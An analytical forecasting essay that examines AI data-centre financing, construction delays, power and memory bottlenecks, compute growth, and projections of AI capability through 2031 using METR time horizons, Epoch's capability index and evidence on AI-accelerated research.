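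This gap can widen fast because it is a small difference between two large numbers. At the latest quarter's pace, the five companies spend about $922 billion a year and bring in about $794 billion in cash from their operations. If their spending grows by 40%, the rate UBS expects for all AI capex in 2027, and we assume their cash from operations grows by 20%, the gap would rise from $127 billion to about $337 billion. A second year at the same rates would take it to about $660 billion. JPMorgan expects companies to raise $450 billion for AI from investment-grade bonds in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Moody's* (2026). That would cover the $337 billion gap but not the $660 billion one.

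In mid-2026 the five companies also had about $770 billion of debt and $2.8 trillion of other commitments, most of which Moody's leaves out of its debt figure. About $1 trillion of those commitments are data-centre leases that have not yet started. Companies can't easily get out of such leases, which makes the forecast for the next two years firmer but the later years riskier, because the rent is due even if customers don't come.

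There is a good case that the largest companies can afford all this. Their $770 billion of debt is slightly less than the cash their operations would generate in a year at the latest pace. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Moodys says unprecedented AI spending threatens credit quality*, Moody's in July counted Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta among the strongest corporate balance sheets in the world and saw no imminent threat to their investment-grade ratings. It saw more immediate pressure on Oracle, which is rated two notches above junk, and on CoreWeave, which is already rated junk. But CoreWeave and similar firms account for only about 8% of the AI capex in UBS's estimate, Asianet Newsable reports. If all of them halved their spending, the total would fall by about 4%. UBS therefore considers delays and mergers more likely than a general collapse.

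Lenders have become more nervous since the summer. In November, the investment bank Jefferies noted that the extra interest investors demand on corporate bonds had risen markedly, as had the price of insurance against default. Its strategist Christopher Wood thinks the spending race may peak in 2026, or at least pause, according to 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). Many private loans to weaker borrowers also fall due between 2027 and 2029 (The Standard's *AI financing driving private credit growth as refinancing risks rise, Moody's says*), so some of those borrowers may have to refinance at higher rates during the build-out.

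In Bank of America's survey, the share of fund managers expecting a hyperscaler to cut its capex within six months jumped from 30% in October to 52% in November, according to Globes' *לראשונה זה 20 שנה*. The 52% is the share of managers who expect a cut, not the probability of one. Even if the probability that at least one of five companies will cut were 52%, each company's chance would be only 14%, assuming equal chances and independent decisions. Five companies make up 80% of UBS's total, so if an average one of them cut its spending by a quarter, the total would fall by 4%.

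The survey is more useful as a sign of future borrowing costs. The managers who answered its global questions oversee $461 billion, according to CNA's *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*. If investors like them sell shares and bonds, borrowing becomes more expensive for every company at once. Because the five companies share this risk, a cut by one makes cuts by the others more likely.

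Financing will probably remain available through 2027, because the largest companies can still borrow more and have already signed many of the contracts. From 2029 to 2031, financing will depend on whether revenue arrives, which can't be determined from the 2026 accounts.

### Queues that money can't shorten

Key4biz reports that buyers have already reserved nearly all the AI memory that manufacturers will make in 2027 and 2028, and that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. A company without a reservation may have to wait until 2029 to expand much, which would leave it three years before the forecast ends.

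Getting electricity takes even longer. A grid connection in Northern Virginia can take up to seven years, and the large gas turbines that utilities normally use can take as long to arrive, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. In some European hubs, a connection can take up to ten years. A developer who joined a seven-year queue today would get power in late 2033. In the slowest regions, most new data centres running on grid power in 2031 will therefore be ones whose developers have already applied for a connection.

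OpenAI's partners have tried to avoid the queue by building 6.8 gigawatts of their own generation, much of it from smaller turbines, piston engines and fuel cells. Crusoe, which built the first Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, puts its cost at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants but not the chips. A building alone typically costs $9–11 billion per gigawatt. The chips cost more than either figure, so the extra expense adds perhaps a fifth to the total cost of a finished gigawatt.

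The evidence on whether it saves time is mixed. Crusoe finished its first two buildings in 12 months, the fastest construction Cleanview has measured, but the next two fell behind schedule. Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, passed one gigawatt on ordinary grid power in March 2026, when it had five times Abilene's capacity.

Private power plants also need pipelines and permits. In March, New Mexico's Land Office blocked a gas pipeline to the Stargate campus there, and Cleanview thinks the project could fall years behind if environmental groups also succeed in slowing the federal permit. In New Jersey, a developer building for Microsoft has repeatedly failed to get an air permit for its engines.

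Local opposition is growing too. Gallup found in March that 71% of American adults opposed AI data centres in their area, and Pew found that the share who consider data centres mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% in January to 54% in the summer (AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*). The same site lists eight projects that residents or courts have contested, blocked or stopped, and 20 large AI sites under construction. These counts don't give a failure rate, because the two lists have different rules for inclusion and many projects are dropped before anyone lists them. Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* reports that lawsuits are holding up a nine-gigawatt project in Utah but that other very large sites are on schedule. So far opposition has probably moved and delayed more capacity than it has prevented, but a state-wide ban or a new federal rule could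 change that.

### Announced, contracted and operating

OpenAI says it has reached its goal of 10 gigawatts of computing capacity in the United States, years before the 2029 deadline. It is counting contracts, and it signed three of the ten gigawatts in the 90 days before the announcement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. Signing a contract is a real milestone, but the capacity can't be used to train models until it is up and running.

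Much less is running. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the servers at Abilene can draw 824 megawatts. Total facility power, which also includes cooling and lighting, is typically about 1.3 times this "IT power" and should be about 1.2 gigawatts at Abilene. Oracle, which owns the chips, reported in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings. It gave no date for the last two, so Epoch AI estimated 1 November by comparing satellite images of one of them with the progress of an earlier building.

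Estimates like this can be wrong. Jacobs explains in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center* that Epoch AI infers a site's power partly from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and that the result can be off by a factor of two depending on how fast the fans run. On 17 April, Epoch AI estimated Abilene's facility power at 0.6 gigawatts. Six days later it halved the estimate because two buildings that looked finished were not yet running.

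News of failure can be just as unreliable. LeMagIT's *IA américaine : Stargate abandonne son premier datacenter* reported in the spring that OpenAI and Oracle were giving up the Abilene campus and that Microsoft would probably take the unfinished buildings. OpenAI and Oracle had dropped only an expansion of the campus. Microsoft took over that expansion, and Oracle kept delivering buildings for OpenAI.

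Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted seven American sites in April, with over nine gigawatts of planned facility power. Only Abilene was operating. Epoch AI expected five of the other six to be complete in the last quarter of 2028 and had no date for the small Ohio site. Stargate's four-year period ends in January 2029, so this schedule leaves almost no room for delay.

Those seven sites would also fall well short of $500 billion. A gigawatt of facility power typically costs about $30 billion, including chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). At about 9.6 gigawatts, the seven sites would cost about $288 billion. By that estimate, finishing all of them on time would pass a $250 billion threshold but miss a $400 billion one. To invest much more than $288 billion, the partners need the campuses they have announced since, such as the one from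 SB Energy.

FutureSearch's *How many gigawatts of total AI data center capacity will OpenAI have* forecasts that OpenAI will have about 2.2 gigawatts in operation at the end of 2027, reasoning that new sites take 18 to 36 months from ground-breaking. LeMagIT gives 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025 because it includes servers that OpenAI rents from all its cloud suppliers. A question about OpenAI's capacity therefore has to specify whether rented servers count.

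### How late is a large site?

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast when five American sites would each pass one gigawatt of facility power. A year later, a forecaster can compare those dates with what happened.

| Site | Forecast | When it passed 1 GW | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | January 2026 | March 2026, in Cleanview | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | February 2026 | January 2026, according to Musk | None |
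| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | March 2026 | Not by November 2026 | At least 8 months |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | Not by November 2026 | At least 6 months |
| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July 2026 | About 1 November 2026, in Epoch AI | About 4 months |

The verdicts on Microsoft and Meta are based on Epoch AI's current figures for IT power, 636 and 676 megawatts. Multiplying these by 1.3 gives about 0.83 and 0.88 gigawatts of facility power. Both sites would still fall short at Abilene's higher ratio of facility power to IT power, about 1.46.

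The median delay is four months, however late the two unfinished sites turn out to be, since both are already above the median. The figure is still uncertain. Epoch AI called Microsoft's site "borderline" from the start, so it may never have been due to pass a full gigawatt, and without it the median is three months. The date for Colossus 2 is Musk's own (Hardwareluxx's *Colossus 2 Supercomputer*), and if the site actually passed a gigawatt in the summer, the median would be above four months.

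A four-month delay is large for forecasts that looked only two to eight months ahead. One way to apply it to the five sites due in late 2028 is to compare it with the whole construction time. Abilene was scheduled to take about 25 months from land clearing to one gigawatt, so four more months would add about a sixth. The five sites have schedules of about three years, so a delay of a sixth would add six months and finish them around the middle of 2029.

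The other compares the delay with the time that was left when Epoch AI made the forecast. New Carlisle was two months away and took two months longer than forecast, while Abilene was eight months away and took four months longer. The median delay across the five sites is 100% of the remaining time, which means the wait doubled. At the end of 2026, the Stargate sites were about two years from completion, so they would be finished in late 2030 if that wait also doubled.

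Both methods give a completion date after Stargate's deadline and before December 2031. The earlier of the two dates seems more likely for sites on the grid, and the later one for sites that depend on a new kind of power plant. Companies' own target dates probably need a larger correction than Epoch AI's, because they tend to be earlier. For example, Oracle was aiming for the end of 2027 at its Michigan campus, according to Aterio (2026), whereas Epoch AI expects the end of 2028.

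For a 2031 forecast, cancellation is a bigger danger than delay. OpenAI has paused its British project and dropped a site in Norway, and measurements of delay at sites that companies built leave out such cases. A cancelled project can also hurt the goal of the company that announced it while hardly changing the world's total computing power, as Microsoft's takeover at Abilene shows.

### From dollars to computing power

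If spending grows by 60% a year and each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power as the year before, the computing power companies buy multiplies by 1.6 × 1.4 = 2.24 each year. Over five years, it multiplies by 2.24⁵, or about 56.

That is a huge increase, but it's slow by recent standards. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, citing Epoch AI, reports that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by 5⁵, or 3,125.

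Training grew so much faster partly because companies ran their chips for longer. For models since 2018, Epoch AI attributes the growth to more chips (1.7 times a year), longer training runs (1.5 times) and faster chips (1.4 times). Multiplied together, these explain growth of about 3.6 times a year, which is only part of the recent fivefold rate. Runs can't keep getting longer at that pace, because a three-month run would take almost two years by 2031, and the model would probably be out of date before it was finished. The 3,125-fold increase that five more years of fivefold growth would produce is therefore not a usable forecast.

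Spending growth of 60% a year is also too high, because it would multiply spending by 10.5 in five years. Goldman Sachs puts AI investment in 2026 at 0.9% of world GDP, so the 2031 figure would be more than 9% of today's world GDP. Even during Britain's railway mania, railway investment peaked at around 7% of GDP, and that was in one country.

UBS's forecasts imply that spending will grow by 40% in 2027 and 7% in 2028. JPMorgan also expects spending to level off in 2028, and the consensus forecast for the hyperscalers is roughly flat until 2030, so a simple way to extend the forecasts is to hold spending at its 2028 level. Heffernan cites Epoch AI's estimate that computing power per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023. The table combines these rates and shows some alternatives, with 2026 values set to 1.

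| Assumptions | Spending in 2031 | Computing power per dollar | Computing power bought in 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending up 60% a year, power per dollar up 40% | 10.5 | 5.4 | 56 |
| UBS for 2027, then 20% a year; power per dollar up 49% | 2.9 | 7.3 | 21 |
| UBS to 2028, then flat; power per dollar up 49% | 1.5 | 7.3 | 11 |
| Spending back at its 2026 level in 2031; power per dollar up 49% | 1.0 | 7.3 | 7 |
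| UBS to 2028, then flat; power per dollar up 25% | 1.5 | 3.1 | 5 |

The third row is the best starting point, though its spending figure could prove too low. In January 2026, Moody's expected these six companies to put $500 billion into data centres that year (Los Angeles Times' *Data centers will need $3 trillion through 2030, Moody's says* (2026)). By July, it estimated their total capex at $785 billion. The two figures may not cover exactly the same spending, but most of the difference is probably a real increase.

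Prices could instead lower the result. The 49% annual gain per dollar applies only to chips, but buildings, cooling and other items make up about $14 billion of the $44 billion cost of a gigawatt of server power. Spending on these items depends on how much electricity the chips use, and the work chips do per watt rises about 34% a year, so including them lowers the combined gain only to about 44% a year and the 11 to about 9. Memory is a bigger worry. If its price keeps rising faster than chips improve, the gain per dollar could be much smaller, as in the last row.

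Even flat spending would require a lot of electricity. The third row adds up to $7.4 trillion from 2027 to 2031, which at $44 billion per gigawatt buys 168 gigawatts of server power. With cooling, that comes to about 220 gigawatts, or about 20 times New York City's peak demand. Companies would need somewhat less new power than that, because new chips can replace old ones at existing sites. Aterio counted about 170 gigawatts of American capacity announced in 2025 alone, but with grid queues of up to seven years, many of those projects won't have power by 2031. This is a reason to lower the 11 rather than raise it.

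The 11 is the ratio of the computing power companies buy in 2031 to what they bought in 2026. The total installed will grow faster because purchases accumulate. If 2026 purchases are 1, the third row gives 2.1, 3.3, 5.0, 7.4 and 11.0 for 2027 through 2031, or about 29 in total. Purchases have recently about tripled each year, so all the chips bought before 2026 add up to roughly half of 2026 purchases, and the stock at the end of 2026 is about 1.5. Even if companies scrap that entire stock by the end of 2031, they would then have about 19 times as much computing power as at the end of 2026.

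About two-thirds of AI computing in 2026 is inference, according to Heffernan, which leaves at most a third for training and research. If that share fell to a fifth by 2031, the 19-fold growth in computing would become about 11-fold for training. A company can still make its largest training run grow faster than this for a while by giving that run a bigger share of its chips.

### When companies stop on purpose

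A company can also have the chips and decide not to use them for its most advanced models. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reported that it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August 2026. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training its latest models, and OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks.

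These pauses are not a reason to lower the forecast of chips or gigawatts, because construction continued and OpenAI moved most of the computing power it took from Astra to other models. That may even have helped the company's revenue, if some of those models were closer to being products. The pauses did set back Astra and the goals that depend on models like it.

Short pauses matter for a 2028 deadline but hardly affect one at the end of 2031. If OpenAI had 16 months of work left on its automated researcher and lost one month in every twelve, it would finish about six weeks late. A pause of a year or more, voluntary or government-ordered, would probably rule out finishing by March 2028 but still leave more than two years before the end of 2031.

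A long pause is most likely when a system becomes capable enough to be dangerous, which is also when the goal is close. Suppose a forecaster puts a 50% chance on OpenAI's systems being good enough by March 2028 and a 20% chance on a long pause before then. If the two were unrelated, the chance of a good enough system and no pause would be 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. But if the chance of a pause is 35% when the systems are that good and 5% when they aren't, which still averages 20%, the chance of a good enough system and no pause falls to 0.5 × 0.65, or about 33%.

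## Projecting AI capability five years ahead

To forecast what AI will be able to do in 2031, most forecasters extend the trend in a measure of capability that has been rising for years, since knowing how many chips companies will have isn't enough. One such measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Another is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score.

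Either measure is easy to extrapolate to 2031, but depending on the assumptions, AI could by then do anywhere from a few weeks to several centuries of human work on its own.

### How METR times a model

METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, the square root of 1 × 4.) METR then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve gives the agent's chance of success, P, on a task that takes a person time t:

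P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

When t equals h, P is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which P is 80%. b measures how quickly P falls as tasks get longer.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for the model and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. These imply that b is about 0.58. On the same curve, the model would reach 99% success only on tasks of about seven seconds or less. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, so the seven-second estimate only illustrates how far a 50% horizon is from dependable work.

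A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate varies widely from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks it always gets right can rely on it for those tasks more than a 50% success rate suggests.

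Horizons have grown from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Lee points out that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and METR can't find a model's limit without tasks it fails. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that its current tasks don't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

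METR has since added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which credits The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Presumably the models succeed at week-long tasks 50% of the time, the rate METR usually uses. Going from 16 to 40 hours in the roughly five months between the two models would mean 1.3 doublings, or one about every four months. But 16 hours was a lower bound, so the real growth may have been slower.

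### How Epoch AI combines benchmarks

A benchmark is only informative about models that get some of its problems right and some wrong. The ECI overcomes this limit by fitting all benchmarks and models together. Each model gets a capability score, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, which measures how quickly scores on it rise with capability. The fitted values are the ones that best reproduce all the published results. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1 (invented numbers). Models with capabilities of 136, 150 and 164 should then score about 20%, 50% and 80% on it. The ECI can place GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra on the same scale even if they never took the same test, as long as results from other models link their tests.

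Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave the model a score of 167 on Epoch's capability index in September, compared with 150 for GPT-5 a year earlier. The index has recently risen by about 14 points a year. At that rate, it would reach about 240 in December 2031, but nobody knows what a model with that score could do.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does. A rise in score from 150 to 160 may therefore be a larger or smaller improvement than a rise from 160 to 170. Time horizons have the same problem even though they are measured in hours, because going from one-hour to two-hour tasks may be much harder than going from 100 to 101 hours. Claims that AI progress is exponential, or that it has accelerated, therefore depend partly on the choice of scale.

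Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, close to the rate METR measures directly. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but both measures mostly use tasks that a computer can grade.

The ECI is also a better guide to the world's best model than to any one company's best model. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 led the index for about a year, but after that the lead changed 17 times, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. A forecast for OpenAI should therefore be less certain than one for the whole industry.

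### Five years on a straight line

The original METR paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have sped up since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time for recent models are mostly around four months. The table below extends these rates for five years from spring 2026, starting from 16 hours at 50% success and three hours at 80%. The three-hour figure is a little cautious, since Naam gives four hours for Mythos Preview. A working year is 2,000 hours.

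| Doubling time | Growth in five years | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 380-fold | about 6,100 hours (3 years) | about 1,100 hours (7 months) |
| 4 months | 33,000-fold | about 520,000 hours (260 years) | about 98,000 hours (49 years) |
| 3.6 months | 104,000-fold | about 1.7 million hours (830 years) | about 310,000 hours (160 years) |

The choice of trend changes the projection by a factor of 86 or more, far more than uncertainty about the starting point does. The 5-to-66-hour interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans a factor of about 13, or 3.7 doublings, which is 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months.

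METR also couldn't test a 260-year task, because nobody could time a person on one. Few such tasks may exist, since METR counts only coherent work that people can't easily split up. A thousand one-hour maths problems, for example, don't make a thousand-hour task. A forecaster can conclude at most from the lower rows that, if the trend holds, AI would be able to do any well-specified software task that a person can.

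It is more useful to estimate when the trend line reaches a task length that matters for a stated goal. OpenAI's automated researcher should be able to handle projects that take a month, or about 167 working hours. From Astra's 40 hours in September 2026, the 50% horizon would reach a month in spring 2027 if it doubles every four months, and around the end of 2027 if it doubles every seven. At the same two rates, the 80% horizon, starting from three hours in spring 2026, would reach a month in spring 2028 or autumn 2029. Whether OpenAI meets its March 2028 deadline could depend on which rate holds, but at either rate AI would handle month-long software tasks well before the end of 2031.

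This assumes that growth stays exponential. METR found that an exponential curve fit the models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. METR didn't try fitting an S-shaped curve, because the horizon has shown no sign of slowing and the early part of an S looks just like an exponential. For the same reason, the data can't rule out an S-shaped curve that levels off before 2031.

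### Why growth may slow

The most obvious reason to expect a slowdown is that computing power for training will probably grow more slowly. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model the time horizon as a result of training compute and better algorithms. They assume that researchers find better algorithms only as fast as their computing budgets allow. From this assumption and the steady growth of both compute and horizons since 2019, they derive that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If compute grows half as fast, the horizon takes twice as long to double.

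Training compute has recently grown fivefold a year. At that rate, the 19-fold increase expected in all installed AI computing by the end of 2031 would take only about 22 months. If Whitfill and colleagues are right, the horizon will therefore grow only as much in five years as it normally would in 22 months.

| Earlier doubling time | Growth in five years | 50% horizon, from 16 hours | 80% horizon, from 3 hours |
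|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 9-fold | about 140 hours | about 26 hours |
| 4 months | 45-fold | about 720 hours | about 135 hours |

Under this model, the 80% horizon would still be less than a month in 2031, even with the faster trend. Starting from Astra's 40 hours would raise the 50% horizons to between 350 and 1,800 hours, or two to eleven months.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of their model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families. This supports the link between compute and horizons, but not the assumption that algorithms improve only as fast as compute grows. The calculation above is rough because it compares the largest training runs with all AI computing, and the two can grow at different rates for a while.

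Companies may also be using up a one-time gain from reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January 2026 update, argues that the recent fast growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets. A company that spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning can increase that amount fiftyfold, to half the total, without buying more chips. After that, reinforcement learning compute can grow only about as fast as the total. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months suggests that this slowdown hadn't started by the autumn, though it could still come in 2027.

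#### What scaling laws can predict

Researchers have found that a language model's error, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls as a power of the compute used to train it. With an exponent of 0.05, close to what OpenAI researchers reported in 2020, a 19-fold increase in compute would multiply the error by 19^−0.05, or about 0.86. That is a 14% cut, for example from 0.76 to 0.66. Another 14% cut would take another 19-fold increase, so steady progress on this measure needs ever larger amounts of compute.

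Even a 14% cut in error could matter a great deal. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has published the company's error figures, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. GPT-4's error was about 0.91, and a later model with an error of about 0.76 began to solve long-standing problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.7 and 0.68 but says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be. A scaling law can therefore help forecast the error in 2031, but not what a model with that error could do.

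The error also doesn't reflect much of the recent progress. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, had a similar error. Over the same period, the time horizon rose from about four minutes to about six hours, mostly because of what companies did after the first stage of training. The error has fallen quickly since then, though the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the way OpenAI measured it may explain the curve's shape. OpenAI also concedes it had little test data.

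#### What long tasks cost

Ord also suggests that the cost of running AI agents may be rising along with the length of the tasks they can do. If a model costs more than a person to complete a week-long task, its time horizon overstates its usefulness. The objection is weaker if the price of running a given model keeps falling, because a task that is too expensive in 2027 could then be cheap in 2031.

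METR has tried to measure AI capability with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The best expenditure horizon was $3,300, which buys 22 hours of human work at METR's assumed wage.

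The contest was a hard test because volunteers had already made the training more than 20 times faster, leaving few easy improvements. But much valuable research is hard in the same way. OpenAI says its median researcher used about $2,400 worth of AI agents per day in October, at list prices, and the top tenth used $23,000 worth or more. The company clearly thinks the agents are worth a lot, but most employers couldn't afford to use them this heavily at those prices.

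### Why growth may speed up

If AI does part of the research that improves AI, each improvement could make the next one come sooner. Suppose the horizon's next doubling takes four months. If every later doubling also takes four months, there are 15 in five years. If problems get harder and each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before, there are fewer than ten, and the horizon grows from 16 hours to about 12,000. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, even infinitely many would take only 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months in total, so the horizon would become infinite before the end of 2029. That can't happen, so something would have to stop the trend, but a small error in estimating the feedback can still lead to a very different forecast for 2031.

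The best evidence of such feedback so far is METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that progress on Anthropic's version of the ECI since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup, and it roughly estimates that AI accounts for 80% of the current acceleration, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

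If that is right, it is a problem for Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which better algorithms depend on more compute. But METR's comparison has weaknesses. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the recent change in pace, and Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check (Infobae).

Naam adds that much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This makes the 80% harder to believe, but it doesn't necessarily contradict METR, because a company can hire more researchers, buy more data and run more experiments without its training compute growing any faster.

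Industry-wide data show much less acceleration in the past year. OpenAI's November report gives a slope of 16.4 ECI points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. OpenAI calculated its slope on an internal version of the index, on which its own models score higher. Even if the difference is real, it is only 17%, which by Naam's rule of thumb would shorten the doubling time from 4.3 months to 3.7. Over five years, that would make the final horizon about five times as long, a small difference compared with the gap between the four-month and seven-month trends.

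An earlier acceleration is clearer, but it may have had another cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress on several measures sped up in 2024, around the time companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Reinforcement learning, which is used to train these models, suits problems with answers that a computer can check, and Epoch AI warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

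How far the feedback can go depends partly on how much faster researchers already work. Anthropic reports that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a personal analysis, METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates from this figure that AI coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree, and the assumption about quality is a big one. In Cotra's square-root model, doubling researchers' output would make discoveries come only 1.4 times as fast.

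Computing power may limit the feedback as well. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* separates improvements that help models of any size from those that help only large ones. An AI agent could find the first kind with small experiments, but testing the second kind takes a lot of computing power, however clever the agent is. METR found no convincing evidence at Anthropic of a bottleneck that would slow progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the study and isn't confident in that conclusion.

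A single acceleration also doesn't prove that a runaway loop has begun. If AI assistance makes research twice as fast and then stays equally helpful, the trend becomes steeper but is still exponential. Growth keeps accelerating only if each new model adds more speed than the increasing difficulty of the problems takes away. The evidence from Anthropic makes some speed-up likely, but it covers one company for one year, so it can't show whether growth will keep accelerating.

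### From tidy tasks to real research

Even a correct forecast of the horizon would apply only to tidy tasks like METR's. METR warns that AI agents do much worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin adds that the tasks involve no other people or agents and that mistakes rarely have serious consequences. He also argues that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

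It is hard to see how models could have improved from 4-minute tasks to day-long ones without becoming more useful to programmers. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and computer use, and reports similar exponential trends there. The horizons differed widely, though, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A model with a week-long horizon in software may therefore have a horizon of minutes in some other job.

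Naam has estimated the gap for AI research itself. At 80% success, the horizons that the ECI implies are 33 times as long as those on real tasks at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Part of the gap exists because METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows the work well can be up to ten times faster. That would leave a factor of three or four for messiness and other differences. Naam argues that the gap is growing. If it instead stayed at 33-fold, it would only mean a delay of about 20 months, the time that five doublings take at the faster trend.

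The success rates that OpenAI published for March and October allow a rough check. The horizons below come from fitting the type of curve METR uses to each month's rates for two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks, with the middle of each range (on a logarithmic scale) as the task length.

| Month | 50% horizon on OpenAI's tasks | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | about 51 minutes | about 13 minutes |
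| October 2026 | about 2.2 hours | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. A curve through two points is unreliable, especially so far outside the range of the data, and researchers may have given the agents different work in October. Still, the October value matches Naam's adjusted estimate of 16 minutes, and Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern, setting a record at 50% but doing no better than older models at 80%. METR says the two horizons have grown at very similar rates over the longer run, so the difference may not last.

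Reliability matters because a company can't hand over a project to an agent that fails half the time unless someone can easily detect the failures. Marcus makes this his main objection to the METR chart in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. The objection is strongest for work that people can't quickly check or repeat. An agent trying to speed up a program can test its code and try again, but a lab may need months to discover that an agent chose the wrong research question.

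AI systems currently do badly at this kind of judgement. In METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished work (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and newer models have come out since, but engineering was clearly not the only obstacle.

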